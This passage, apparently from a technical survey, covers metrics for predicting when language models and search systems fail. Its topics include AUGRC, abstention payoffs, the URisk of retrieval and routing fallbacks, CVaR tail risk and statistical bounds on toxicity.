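For right-or-wrong answers and a large set of prompts, AUGRC depends only on the model's accuracy a and the predictor's AUROC:

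AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

AUGRC is half the probability that two randomly drawn prompts are both failures, or are a failure and a success that the predictor ranks in the wrong order. (Traub and colleagues leave out the half in their description.) AUGRC therefore always ranks predictors of the same model in the same order as AUROC does, so someone choosing between two probes for one model learns nothing more from it.

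AUGRC is also useful when the model changes. For GPT-OSS-20B and its linear probe, the formula gives an AUGRC of 0.035 at low reasoning effort and 0.030 at high effort. The probe was worse at finding failures at high effort, but the model failed less often, so slightly fewer wrong answers were accepted.

### How many prompts a system can safely answer

An evaluator can also fix the highest acceptable error rate and measure how many prompts the system can answer within it, instead of averaging over the whole curve. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores pairs of a language model and a predictor by the share of prompts they can answer with error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The predictor may use the prompt and the model's activations but not the answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues score pairs because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable and would otherwise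 get the best score.

With a tolerance of 20%, a system using A could answer three of the eight prompts, and a system using B could answer four. At 10%, each could answer two. At 5%, the system using A could answer one, and the system using B could answer none.

The first results covered 41 models, the best of which were versions of GPT-4o. For each model, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained twelve simple predictors on the text of questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, for a total of 492 model-predictor pairs. Most predictors performed close to chance or a constant forecast, and the best reached an AUROC near 0.7. The researchers also reported Winkler's rescaled Brier score, which, like the skill score above, gives 0 to a constant forecast of the model's average success. The best values were around 0.15.

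At a tolerance of 20%, the top pairs could still answer a good share of the questions, but that tolerance wasn't very demanding, since the most accurate model already answered 75% of them correctly. The share dropped sharply at 10% and was close to zero for every pair below 5%. The leading pairs also changed with the tolerance. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that the predictors hadn't seen in training, the shares were lower and different pairs led.

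These shares are slightly optimistic because the benchmark chooses each cutoff using the same questions it scores. A company has to choose its cutoff before it sees the prompts the cutoff will apply to. With strict tolerances, there can also be little evidence for a cutoff. If a system answers 50 test prompts and gets two wrong, its measured error rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%.

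PredictaBoard's main measure also depends only on the order of the predictions. On the eight prompts, C would get the best possible result, because the benchmark would set the right cutoff for it (somewhere between 96% and 97% for a tolerance of 20%). A user who took C's probabilities literally and answered every prompt that C rated above 80% would be wrong 40% of the time. PredictaBoard reports the Brier score separately, and that score is more relevant for anyone who intends to take the probabilities literally.

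### What a wrong answer costs

An error tolerance limits the average over all answers. On a particular prompt, the decision depends on what a wrong answer costs compared with what a right one is worth. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected payoff of

p − (1 − p)L

The expected score from answering is above zero when p > L/(1 + L), where p is the probability that the answer is right and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. If we set t = L/(1 + L), or equivalently L = t/(1 − t), the system should answer when p > t. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

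If each attempt loses c points for the computing or time it uses, whatever the result, the threshold rises from t to t + c(1 − t). This deduction can matter a great deal for a long task, and only a prediction made before the attempt can help avoid it.

The next table applies the rule to the predicted probabilities and gives the expected total over the eight prompts. Abstaining on every prompt would score 0.

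| Threshold t | Penalty | True success rates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.90 | 1.80 | 2.70 | 1.60 |
| 0.67 | 2 | 2.05 | 0.10 | 2.05 | −1.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.20 | −4.80 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −24.00 |

C's forecasts are all above 90%, so the system answers every prompt and scores worst at every threshold, even though C ranks the prompts perfectly. At a penalty of 2, A scores nearly two points lower than B because it leads the system to answer P8. At the two higher thresholds, only A matches the best possible result. Its 70% forecast for P8 is badly wrong, but it is below those thresholds, so the system abstains.

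The Brier score is an average over these decisions, up to a factor of two. Multiplying all the payoffs by 1 − t makes a right answer worth 1 − t and a wrong one worth −t. A predictor that gives a prompt a probability f of a right answer will answer it at every threshold below f and refuse it at every threshold above. If the answer would have been wrong, the loss averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is f²/2. If it would have been right, the average loss from refusing is (1 − f)²/2. In both cases, the average loss is half the Brier score on that prompt.

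A researcher who doesn't know the users' thresholds can therefore reasonably use the Brier score, which treats all thresholds as equally likely. The hospital with a threshold of 90% should compute the payoff at 90%. On these prompts it would choose A, although B has the better Brier score.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) recommends putting the rule into benchmarks. Each question would include the penalty and an instruction to answer only if more than t confident. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Most benchmarks now give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which sets L and t to zero. Any answer with a nonzero chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

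This kind of grading makes a good failure predictor look harmful. Answering all eight prompts gives 4.8 correct answers on average, and answering only the five with success rates above 50% gives 3.95. Accuracy over all eight prompts falls from 60% to 49%, even though the expected number of wrong answers falls from 3.2 to 1.05.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm of a wrong answer depends on the user and the question, which makes any choice of penalty arbitrary. They argue that stating the threshold at least makes the test fair, and that a reliable model should do well at every threshold it is given. Such a model doesn't have to report a probability, because an evaluator can check its behaviour by comparing its accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

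### Models as judges of their own chances

A model that is told the payoffs can act as its own failure predictor. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on four-option multiple-choice questions from a medical exam, a general knowledge test (MMLU) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA). A refusal always scored 0, and the payoffs for right and wrong answers were +1 and −8, +1 and −4, +4 and −1, or +8 and −1. Under the first pair of payoffs, a model should answer only if it is at least 89% sure. Under the last two, even a random guess gains points on average.

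Stating the payoffs changed surprisingly little. On the science questions with the harshest penalty, the average score per question rose from −3.66 to −3.47, although refusing every question would have scored 0. In an extreme version where a right answer scored 0 and a wrong one lost a point, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. They could do the arithmetic, though, because they refused 93% to 99% of the time when the same gamble was about picking one of four boxes, with no question to answer.

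Wu and colleagues then split the task into three separate calls, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence and decided whether to submit the answer. This raised the average score to −1.31 on the science questions, from −0.36 to just above zero on MMLU, and from −0.57 to −0.16 on the medical exam. Doing the three steps within a single prompt did not consistently improve scores. Where guessing was the better strategy, the separate calls lowered the average scores slightly because the models sometimes abstained when they should have answered.

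A model can score low in this experiment because it can't answer the questions correctly, misestimates its chance of being right, or makes the wrong decision given that chance. An ordinary program can prevent the last mistake by comparing the model's stated probability with the threshold. Wu and colleagues left this comparison to the model because they wanted to study its decisions, so their results understate what the same forecasts could achieve with a fixed rule.

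More recent models also answer too readily. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. The instructions stated the credit for abstaining, at levels equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had refused every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the submitted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

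A simple way to predict failure is to have the model answer twice, judge whether its two answers agree, and abstain if they don't. In tests under ordinary grading with no stated penalty, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the scoring rule in the prompt, it scored higher than answering once for every model at every penalty, though at a penalty of zero the model instead picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The method needs three calls per question instead of one.

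These experiments used short questions, and the models could see or draft an answer before deciding. Forecasts based only on a description of the task seem weaker. Ren and colleagues asked models to rate how well they would do on a whole prediction task, as a number from 1 to 5, a number from 0 to 1 or an expected AUROC. These ratings predicted performance less reliably than the spread of the models' actual predictions did. Pacchiardi and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that models trained to forecast their own success on a question did so satisfactorily on familiar tasks but struggled on new ones.

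For agents that carry out long tasks, the same review cites a 2024 report that a software engineering agent's failures could not be reliably anticipated. Agents have improved greatly since then, so that result is weak evidence about current ones. The payoff is also harder to define for an agent, because it can finish half of a task or do damage on the way to a correct result, and a single probability of success doesn't cover those cases.

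### Whether absolute costs make a baseline unnecessary

Unlike URisk, the payoff score counts a mistake even if the baseline makes it too. At a penalty of 2, A loses an expected 1.85 points for answering P8, regardless of what the baseline did. The payoff score also sets the weight of a wrong answer through the penalty, which a user can dispute, instead of through α.

The comparison with a baseline is still needed, because the payoff score gives the same point for every right answer, including those that users already had. Suppose the current system answers all eight prompts, and the penalty is 1. One new system refuses only P7, and another refuses P1, P7 and P8. Both raise the expected total from 1.6 to 2.0, so the payoff score doesn't distinguish them, even though the second refuses a prompt that the current system gets right 95% of the time.

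We can apply URisk to the payoffs, with the current system as the baseline. The system that refuses only P7 has a mean gain of 0.05 and no loss. The other system has a mean gain of 0.1625 and a mean loss of 0.1125. Their scores are 0.05 and −0.0625 at α = 1, and they tie again at α = 0.

The baseline therefore matters to the choice between two systems only if taking away a good answer is worse than never having given it. In a new service, nobody relies on the answer to P1 yet, so the payoff score is enough.

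## Whether acting on a prediction beats the default

When a system predicts a failure, it might send the prompt to another model, rewrite the prompt or add documents from a search. Any of these can produce a worse answer than the default, whereas the worst abstaining can do is withhold a good answer. To see whether the prediction was worth acting on, an evaluator needs the outcomes with and without the action for every prompt. The baseline is the system that always gives the default answer, and a predictor affects the comparison only through the actions it triggers.

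Let b be the outcome under the default and a the outcome with the action. Let z be 1 if the prediction triggers the action and 0 if it doesn't. The difference from the default on that prompt is

d = z(a − b)

URisk can be computed directly from these differences, and it weights each loss 1 + α times as heavily as a gain. Prompts on which the system doesn't act contribute nothing, so a predictor that never triggers the action scores 0 at every α.

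A failure predictor estimates b, but the decision depends on a − b. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies systems that add retrieved documents to a prompt, and treats predicting whether the documents will improve the model's answer as a separate task from predicting the quality of the finished answer. If a question is just as hard with the documents as without them, even a perfect forecast of failure is no help in deciding whether to add them.

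### A good prediction and a harmful fallback

Suppose the default is the current model from the running example, and the fallback adds retrieved documents to the prompt. The documents supply missing facts for some prompts and cause errors on others. A and B again assign the eight true success rates to the prompts, each in its own order, and the system uses the fallback when the predicted chance of success is below 65%.

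| Prompt | Default | With documents | Difference | A triggers the fallback | B triggers the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | no | no |
| P2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | no | no |
| P3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | no | no |
| P4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 | yes | no |
| P5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 | yes | yes |
| P6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | yes | yes |
| P7 | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 | yes | yes |
| P8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 | no | yes |

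B triggers the fallback on exactly the four prompts that the model is most likely to fail. A predictor that knew every success rate would do the same. The result is still worse than the default:

| Policy | Mean gain | Mean loss | URisk, α = 0 | URisk, α = 1 | URisk, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback when A predicts below 65% | 0.0563 | 0.0500 | 0.0063 | −0.0438 | −0.2438 |
| Fallback when B predicts below 65% | 0.0375 | 0.0500 | −0.0125 | −0.0625 | −0.2625 |
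| Fallback on every prompt | 0.0625 | 0.0500 | 0.0125 | −0.0375 | −0.2375 |
| Fallback only where it helps | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

A does slightly better than B because of A's one large mistake. A triggers the fallback on P4, where the documents help a lot, but not on P8, where they barely help. Adding documents to every prompt, with no predictor, beats both.

The order changes at a threshold of 40%. B triggers the fallback only on P7 and P8, which gives a mean gain of 0.0375 and no losses. A triggers it on P6 and P7, which gives a mean gain of 0.0313 and a mean loss of 0.0125. B is clearly better at this threshold, although its forecasts and the fallback are the same as before, so evaluators who compare predictors this way should choose the threshold beforehand, using other prompts.

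### Early evidence from TREC 2014

The 2014 TREC web track gave search researchers a chance to test this. Collins-Thompson and colleagues report that the track made performance prediction an optional part of its risk-sensitive task, and that three teams submitted predictions with at least one run. Two runs, uogTrq1 from the University of Glasgow and wistud.runE from TU Delft, used performance prediction to limit risk. TREC's published results include their URisk on NDCG@20 against a baseline from the Terrier search platform.

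| Run | α = 0 | α = 5 | Mean gain | Mean loss | α at which URisk is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uogTrq1 | 0.0290 | −0.2397 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.54 |
| wistud.runE | 0.0016 | −0.3326 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.02 |

The last three columns are calculated from the first two in the same way as for the 2013 runs. Both 2014 runs are worse than the baseline if a loss counts double. The Terrier baseline's average was 0.260, so the losses of uogTrq1 are about a fifth of that average, and those of wistud.runE about a quarter.

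Prediction evidently didn't make these runs safe, but it may not have caused the losses either, because each run could also differ from the baseline in how it ranks documents. A fair test would compare each system's results with its predictor switched on and off.

The choice of default also affects which queries count as losses. ERR@20 mainly rewards a relevant page near the top of the results. On this measure, the track's baselines from the search engines Terrier and Indri differed by more than 0.10 on 17 of the 50 queries and by more than 0.20 on seven. Terrier's score was at least 50% higher on 18 queries, and Indri's on six. A system that chose the better engine for each query could have beaten both baselines.

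### Choosing between search systems

Chifu and colleagues tried using predictors of search quality to make that kind of choice. On 249 queries, they chose between BM25 with and without query expansion, and between BM25 and SPLADE, a neural search system. They also computed an oracle result by taking the higher of the two systems' scores on each query.

The oracle is useful for another reason. Since it scores max(a, b) on every query, three published averages are enough to recover the gains and losses of switching every query from the default to the alternative:

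mean gain = oracle's average − default's average

mean loss = oracle's average − alternative's average

Average NDCG was 0.5106 for BM25, 0.5322 for BM25 with expansion, and 0.5393 for an oracle that picks the better of the two for each query. Expanding every query therefore gains 0.0287 on average and loses 0.0071, and its URisk stays positive until α reaches about 3. A selector could improve on expanding every query by at most 0.0071, the amount lost on queries that expansion harmed.

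The best selector, a classifier trained on past queries, reached 0.5325, which is 0.0219 better than plain BM25. Expanding every query without a predictor gives 0.0216 of that gain. The selector recovered about 4% of the avoidable loss. In the choice between BM25 and SPLADE, the oracle reached 0.5476 and the best selector 0.5121, while SPLADE alone averaged only 0.4517 on these queries. The selector's gain was again about 4% of the possible improvement over BM25, and it wasn't statistically significant.

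Chifu and colleagues tried simpler rules before training a classifier. One rule chose between two systems by applying a threshold to a single predictor, but for most thresholds this was no better than always using the better system. UQC made better choices than a predictor that averages BM25 scores, even though its correlation with BM25's results was lower (0.41 against 0.46). Another rule predicted the quality of both configurations and chose the one with the higher prediction. It failed because it chose the same configuration for every query.

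*Breaking Flat* helps explain why such choices are difficult. It tested 13 predictors with eight search systems on 97 queries. The best predictor ranked the queries by a single system's average precision with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.381. When it ranked the eight systems on a single query instead, its tau fell to 0.085, and no predictor exceeded 0.117. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.117 means ordering about 56% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

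Different systems often retrieve many of the same documents for a query, so a predictor has less information for comparing systems than for comparing unrelated queries. The systems' retrieval scores may also be on different scales, which would hurt predictors that use the spread of scores. The best predictor for ordering systems used the text of the query and documents instead. Across the 13 predictors, the correlation between skill at ordering queries and skill at ordering systems was −0.05 on average precision and 0.52 on NDCG@10.

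A search engine can merge the results of several systems instead of choosing one. *Beyond Correlations* (2026) weights each system by the predicted quality of its results, and reports that this improves retrieval. A wrong prediction then shifts the weights a little instead of discarding the better list. Written answers are harder to merge, since two answers that contradict each other can't be averaged.

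### Choosing among rewritten queries

Rewriting a query gives a system many versions to choose from. In *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite each of 56 queries 30 times, five times with each of six methods. For every version, a search system retrieved documents, and a language model wrote an answer from the top five. The researchers scored each answer by how well it supported a list of facts that human assessors had drawn up. They then used the predictors to choose one version of each query.

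| How the system chooses the query | Answer score with BM25 | Answer score with dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Always the original query | 0.273 | 0.377 |
| Always the best single rewriting method | 0.371 | 0.401 |
| Best of 25 predictors | 0.398 | 0.421 |
| Oracle for retrieval quality (NDCG@5) | 0.395 | 0.392 |
| Oracle for answer score | 0.511 | 0.533 |

(Dense retrieval matches queries to documents by comparing vectors that represent their meaning.)

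Using the best predictor to choose among rewrites improves on the original query by 0.125 with BM25, but most of that gain comes from the rewriting itself. A company that already rewrites its queries would gain only 0.027 from choosing among the rewrites, or 0.020 with dense retrieval. Even these figures are optimistic, because the best predictor was picked from 25 on the same 56 queries used to measure the gains. With BM25, 11 of the 25 predictors beat the best single rewriting method, and with dense retrieval seven did.

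Perfect knowledge of retrieval quality would not have helped much. With BM25, choosing the version with the best documents raised NDCG@5 from 0.285 to 0.644, but the answers were no better than with the best predictor, which picks the version with the rarest word. A list of documents can score well when every document covers the same point, but an answer needs documents that together cover all the points.

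Correlation was also a poor guide to how well the chosen versions scored. It depends on the whole predicted ranking, while a selector uses only the top. With BM25, two predictors based on word statistics had almost the same correlation with answer scores across the versions of a query (0.244 and 0.243), but the versions they chose scored 0.362 and 0.398.

Arabzadeh and colleagues report averages, so it is unclear how many of the original queries gave better answers than the chosen rewrites. If the oracle could also choose the original query, a selector's mean loss against that query can't exceed the gap between the selector and the oracle, which is 0.113 for the best predictor with BM25. That predictor's URisk at α = 5 could therefore be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.125, with 0.125 being the value if no rewrite did worse than its original query. Measuring the actual losses would require the scores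 for individual queries.

The oracle's score of 0.511 is probably too high a ceiling, because the oracle takes the best of about 30 scores, and some of those will be high by luck. If the same versions went through the system again, the oracle's earlier choices would probably score lower.

### Whether retrieved documents help

*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) reports a large experiment on the question raised by the small case, whether to add documents at all. It compared answers with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages for each question, using two open models of 8 and 10 billion parameters, two retrieval methods and three question sets, with 3,600 test questions from each set.

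In part of the study, GPT-4o judged answers from Falcon3-10B, and BM25 retrieved the documents. The oracle again makes it possible to calculate the gains and losses from adding documents to every prompt.

| Question set | Without documents | With documents | Oracle | Mean gain | Mean loss | α at which URisk is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.380 | 0.477 | 0.558 | 0.178 | 0.081 | 1.2 |
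| HotpotQA | 0.317 | 0.525 | 0.587 | 0.270 | 0.062 | 3.4 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.821 | 0.198 | 0.057 | 2.5 |

Retrieval helps on average in all three sets, but it also causes substantial losses. On NQ-Open, a developer who considered a loss three times as bad as a gain would do better to add no documents than to add them to every prompt. Any inconsistency in the judge's scores inflates both the gains and the losses, so the true losses may be somewhat smaller.

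Dado and colleagues trained predictors to estimate the gain from using the documents directly. One reads the question and the documents. Another, Internal Prober, examines the model's activations with and without the documents before the model writes anything. Bert-Gen-2A, which takes the most computation, reads both finished answers, one written with the documents and one without. The system then uses the documents whenever the predicted gain is above zero.

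On HotpotQA, with gain measured by how similar the answers were to the reference answer, these predictors had correlations of 0.375, 0.484 and 0.733. But when GPT-4o judged the chosen answers, Bert-Gen-2A came last:

| Policy on HotpotQA | Correlation with gain in similarity | Similarity score of chosen answers | GPT-4o's score of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on every prompt | – | 0.812 | 0.525 |
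| Predictor using question and documents | 0.375 | 0.812 | 0.519 |
| Internal Prober | 0.484 | 0.815 | 0.530 |
| Bert-Gen-2A | 0.733 | 0.820 | 0.513 |

Bert-Gen-2A did make the best choices by the similarity measure it had learned to predict. It had probably learned quirks of that measure as well as what makes an answer good. It did worse than using documents on every prompt, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a version trained on a different measure did significantly better than that default, at 0.533. The experiment therefore shows that correlation with a convenient measure of quality may not carry over to the measure that matters, but it doesn't show that high correlation is harmful.

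Another drawback of the training target is that it measures gain differently from URisk. Dado and colleagues define gain as the logarithm of the ratio between the two quality scores, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.10 counts as much as one from 0.10 to 1.00. URisk uses plain differences, so the second rise counts ten times as much.

They also report how often each selector chose the better answer, which can mislead in the opposite way. On NQ-Open, one version of Bert-Gen-2A chose the better answer on 57.9% of questions, while using documents every time did so on 58.6%. The selector's answers were still better on average (0.492 against 0.477), presumably because most of its mistakes were on questions where the choice made little difference.

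The choice of default can make a selector look much better than it is. The study reports most results as the share of the gap recovered between using documents every time and the oracle. For Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open with BM25, the predictor that reads the question and documents recovered 54% of that gap when answers were scored by whether the reference answer implies them. But using documents every time lowered the model's score on this measure from 0.439 to 0.329. The selector scored 0.442, only 0.003 better than never using documents. Comparing it with the better of the two fixed policies would have shown how small the gain was.

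### Routing between language models

Sending a prompt to another language model is the same kind of decision. Suppose the fallback is model X from the earlier example, which does much better than the current model on P5 to P8 but usually fails on P3.

If B sends X every prompt with a predicted chance of success below 65%, X answers P5 to P8. The average success rate rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and no prompt's success rate falls. Using X for every prompt gives only 0.70 and takes twice as many calls to X. The same forecasts and threshold made the system worse with retrieved documents.

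At a threshold of 75%, B also sends P3 to X. The average falls to 0.675, still well above the default. The mean gain is 0.15 and the mean loss is 0.075, so URisk is zero at α = 1 and −0.30 at α = 5. In a chart of average quality against cost, this router would look like a modest improvement for five calls to X, and the chart would not show that answers to P3 had gone from usually right to usually wrong.

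It therefore matters whether a routing benchmark reports losses on single prompts or only average quality and cost. If it releases each model's outcome on each prompt, anyone can choose a default and calculate the mean gain and mean loss. An oracle's average still puts an upper limit on the losses when only averages are available.

### Separating the predictor from the action

URisk against a default system judges the predictor and the action together, so a poor result may be the action's fault. Two more comparisons help to tell them apart. The oracle shows how much the action could achieve with perfect choices, and taking the action on the same number of prompts at random shows what it achieves with no prediction. Here are the average improvements over the default when B triggers each fallback on P5 to P8:

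| Fallback | Four prompts at random | B's four prompts | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | 0.006 | −0.013 | 0.063 |
| Model X | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.175 |

The documents could have improved the average by 0.063, but B did worse than chance because the prompts the model tends to fail weren't the ones the documents helped. A developer could lower the threshold, as above, or train a predictor on the difference a − b. If the oracle's improvement had been close to zero, no predictor could have made the fallback worthwhile.

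These comparisons require the outcomes of both the default answer and the fallback for every test prompt, including prompts where the predictor would have left the default in place. A company's ordinary logs don't contain both, because each user gets only one. The company can rerun a sample of past prompts both ways, or it can use the fallback on a small random share of new prompts regardless of the prediction. With random assignment, it can estimate the average effect on a group of prompts, but not the loss on any single prompt.

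## Rare and severe failures

URisk measures the risk of falling below a baseline. "Risk" can also mean a large loss on a few prompts, whatever the baseline did, or the chance that a rare failure will happen at least once among many prompts. A system can do well in one sense and badly in another. Model X has a URisk of −0.275 against the current model at α = 5, mostly because it usually fails on P3. But on each model's worst quarter of the prompts, X fails 72.5% of the time and the current model 82.5%. Neither figure can be used to assess a failure that happens once in 10,000 prompts, because it would almost certainly not appear in a set of eight.

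### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst given share of cases, comes from finance. If the share β doesn't correspond to a whole number of the n cases, a general formula counts the last one in part:

CVaR = minimum over ζ of [ζ + (1/(βn)) Σ max(0, loss − ζ)]

The best ζ is the loss at the edge of the tail, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it.

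CVaR here is the mean rank error on the worst quarter of the prompts, which is two of the eight. A's two largest errors are 0.5 and 0.125, so its CVaR is 0.3125. B's errors are all 0.125, so its CVaR is also 0.125. Kendall's tau, sMARE and URisk did not distinguish the two predictors.

| Share of prompts | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Worst half | 0.219 | 0.125 |
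| Worst quarter | 0.3125 | 0.125 |
| Worst eighth | 0.500 | 0.125 |

An older measure, value at risk (VaR), is the loss at the edge of the tail. With the worst quarter as the tail, VaR is 0.125 for both predictors, because it doesn't depend on how bad the cases beyond the edge are. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, prefer CVaR for this reason. (Some papers label both measures by where the tail starts, so CVaR at 0.9 covers the worst 10%.)

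CVaR can mislead if the loss it averages doesn't reflect how dangerous each mistake is. The predictor that underrates P1 also has a CVaR of 0.3125, although its mistake is less dangerous than A's. When each rank error is again weighted by the model's chance of failure, CVaR over the worst quarter is 0.281 for A, 0.103 for B and 0.044 for the predictor that underrates P1.

### The worst-served meanings of one query

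The tail can also consist of different meanings of the same prompt. Somebody who searches for "jaguar" may want the car or the animal, and a list of results that suits most users can be useless to the rest. *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (Takehi, Diaz and Sakai, 2025) applies CVaR to the possible meanings of a single query. Its measure, VRisk, computes how far the results shown fall short of the best possible results for each meaning. It then averages these losses over the worst-served share of users, given the probability of each meaning.

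One example is a search query that has one meaning for 51% of users and another for 49%. The engine can show two pages, and each page is relevant to only one meaning. Showing two pages for the majority meaning gives an average relevance of 0.51, while showing one page for each meaning gives 0.50. An engine that maximises average relevance therefore shows 49% of users no relevant pages. Over the worst-served 10% of users, VRisk is 1.0 for the majority-only list and 0.5 for the mixed list. The mixed list has the lower VRisk whenever β, the share of worst-served users considered, is below 98%.

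Many existing diversity measures compute quality separately for each meaning and then take the weighted average. Takehi and colleagues show that the result often equals the ordinary quality score. This happens when quality is a plain sum over the pages shown, because averaging over meanings and adding up the pages give the same total in either order.

The paper also introduces VRisker, a ranking method that fills the list from the top, adding at each step the document that lowers VRisk most. The tests used two sets of search queries (95 and 50 queries, with about six meanings per query) and film ratings from 42,902 users, with genres as the meanings. With β at 5%, VRisker cut the tail loss by about 20–30% compared with ranking by average relevance, and average quality fell by 3–5%. The best result, on one of the search sets with 25-document lists, was a 33% cut with a 2% fall in quality.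 Most established diversification methods were hardly more robust than ranking by average relevance.

VRisker optimised the same measure used to score it, and it used known relevance grades, which a real search engine would have to estimate, so its gains would probably be smaller in practice. None of the tests involved a language model, though Takehi and colleagues suggest extending the idea to question answering. Ambiguous prompts raise the same problem, and a single written answer often covers only one meaning.

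Takehi and colleagues decided against judging a list of search results by the query meaning it served worst, because a search engine would then have to make its results worse for nearly everyone to serve a meaning that one user in a million had in mind. Under CVaR, such a meaning counts only in proportion to its share of the tail.

### Statistical bounds on the tail

A CVaR measured on test prompts is an estimate, and the true value may be worse. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applied methods for bounding such measures to choosing a system prompt, the standing instructions a company puts before every user's message. In the paper, a loss is the score of a single response, and a risk is a summary of the losses over all users, such as the mean, VaR or CVaR. For each candidate prompt, the method uses a set of test queries to compute an upper bound on the risk. It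 keeps only the candidates whose bound is below a limit the company has chosen, and the company can then pick the most helpful of those. With a confidence level of 95%, there is at most a 5% chance that the method keeps any candidate whose true risk exceeds the limit.

The bound comes from the sorted test losses. With n test queries, a standard inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the observed share of losses below any given level is within

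ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

of the true share. For 3,500 queries, ε is 0.023. To be safe, the method has to assume that the top 2.3% of cases have the maximum loss of 1, since the test may have missed them. Even if all 3,500 responses had a loss of 0, the bound on CVaR over the worst 10% would be 0.23. Zollo and colleagues used a tighter inequality for the tail, but all the bounds they considered shrink only with the square root of n.

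The main experiment compared 20 system prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 queries. It required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score below 0.05. The prompt with the most helpful responses on average failed this requirement on new queries, while the prompt chosen by the method met it. Because the requirement limits only VaR, the other 7.5% of responses could be as toxic as the scale allows.

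The guarantee also requires test queries drawn from the same population as the real ones. When Zollo and colleagues applied a bound computed from ordinary queries to deliberately hostile ones, the median toxicity slightly exceeded it (0.00083 against 0.00078). Correcting for the change in queries gave a valid bound of 0.0154, about 19 times the actual median.

Chen and colleagues extended the approach to filtering individual responses. Their system samples several responses to a prompt and discards those whose automatic toxicity score is above a cutoff. If none are left, it declines to answer. Chen and colleagues use human-rated responses to set the cutoff so that CVaR on the human ratings stays below a limit. They tested the system with Llama 2 on 10,000 prompts, using a second automatic scorer in place of the human raters.

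The automatic score acts as a failure predictor here. As its rank correlation with the "human" ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.78, the system needed fewer samples to find an acceptable response. The system stayed within the limit at every correlation, because a poor predictor leads to a stricter cutoff.

Chen and colleagues' main theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many prompts, although they claim finite-sample guarantees. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing methods are either too cautious or lack a rigorous finite-sample guarantee. It reports a method that has such a guarantee and reduces the gap between the risk limit and the actual risk by up to 79%. Another follow-up, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), drops the requirement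 that new prompts resemble the old ones. Its method adjusts the system as results come in, so it controls risk only on average over a long run, with no guarantee for the next few prompts.

### The arithmetic of rarity

If each prompt has a probability p of causing a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% over 1,000 prompts and 63% over 10,000. A service that answers a million prompts a day would average about 100 such failures daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure probability by the number of prompts to compare models, and reports that some models with similar benchmark scores differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures.

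A test without failures is weaker evidence than it looks. The highest failure rate that would still produce m clean results 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is close to

p = 3/m

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million prompts. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and more if many of the test prompts are near-copies of one another.

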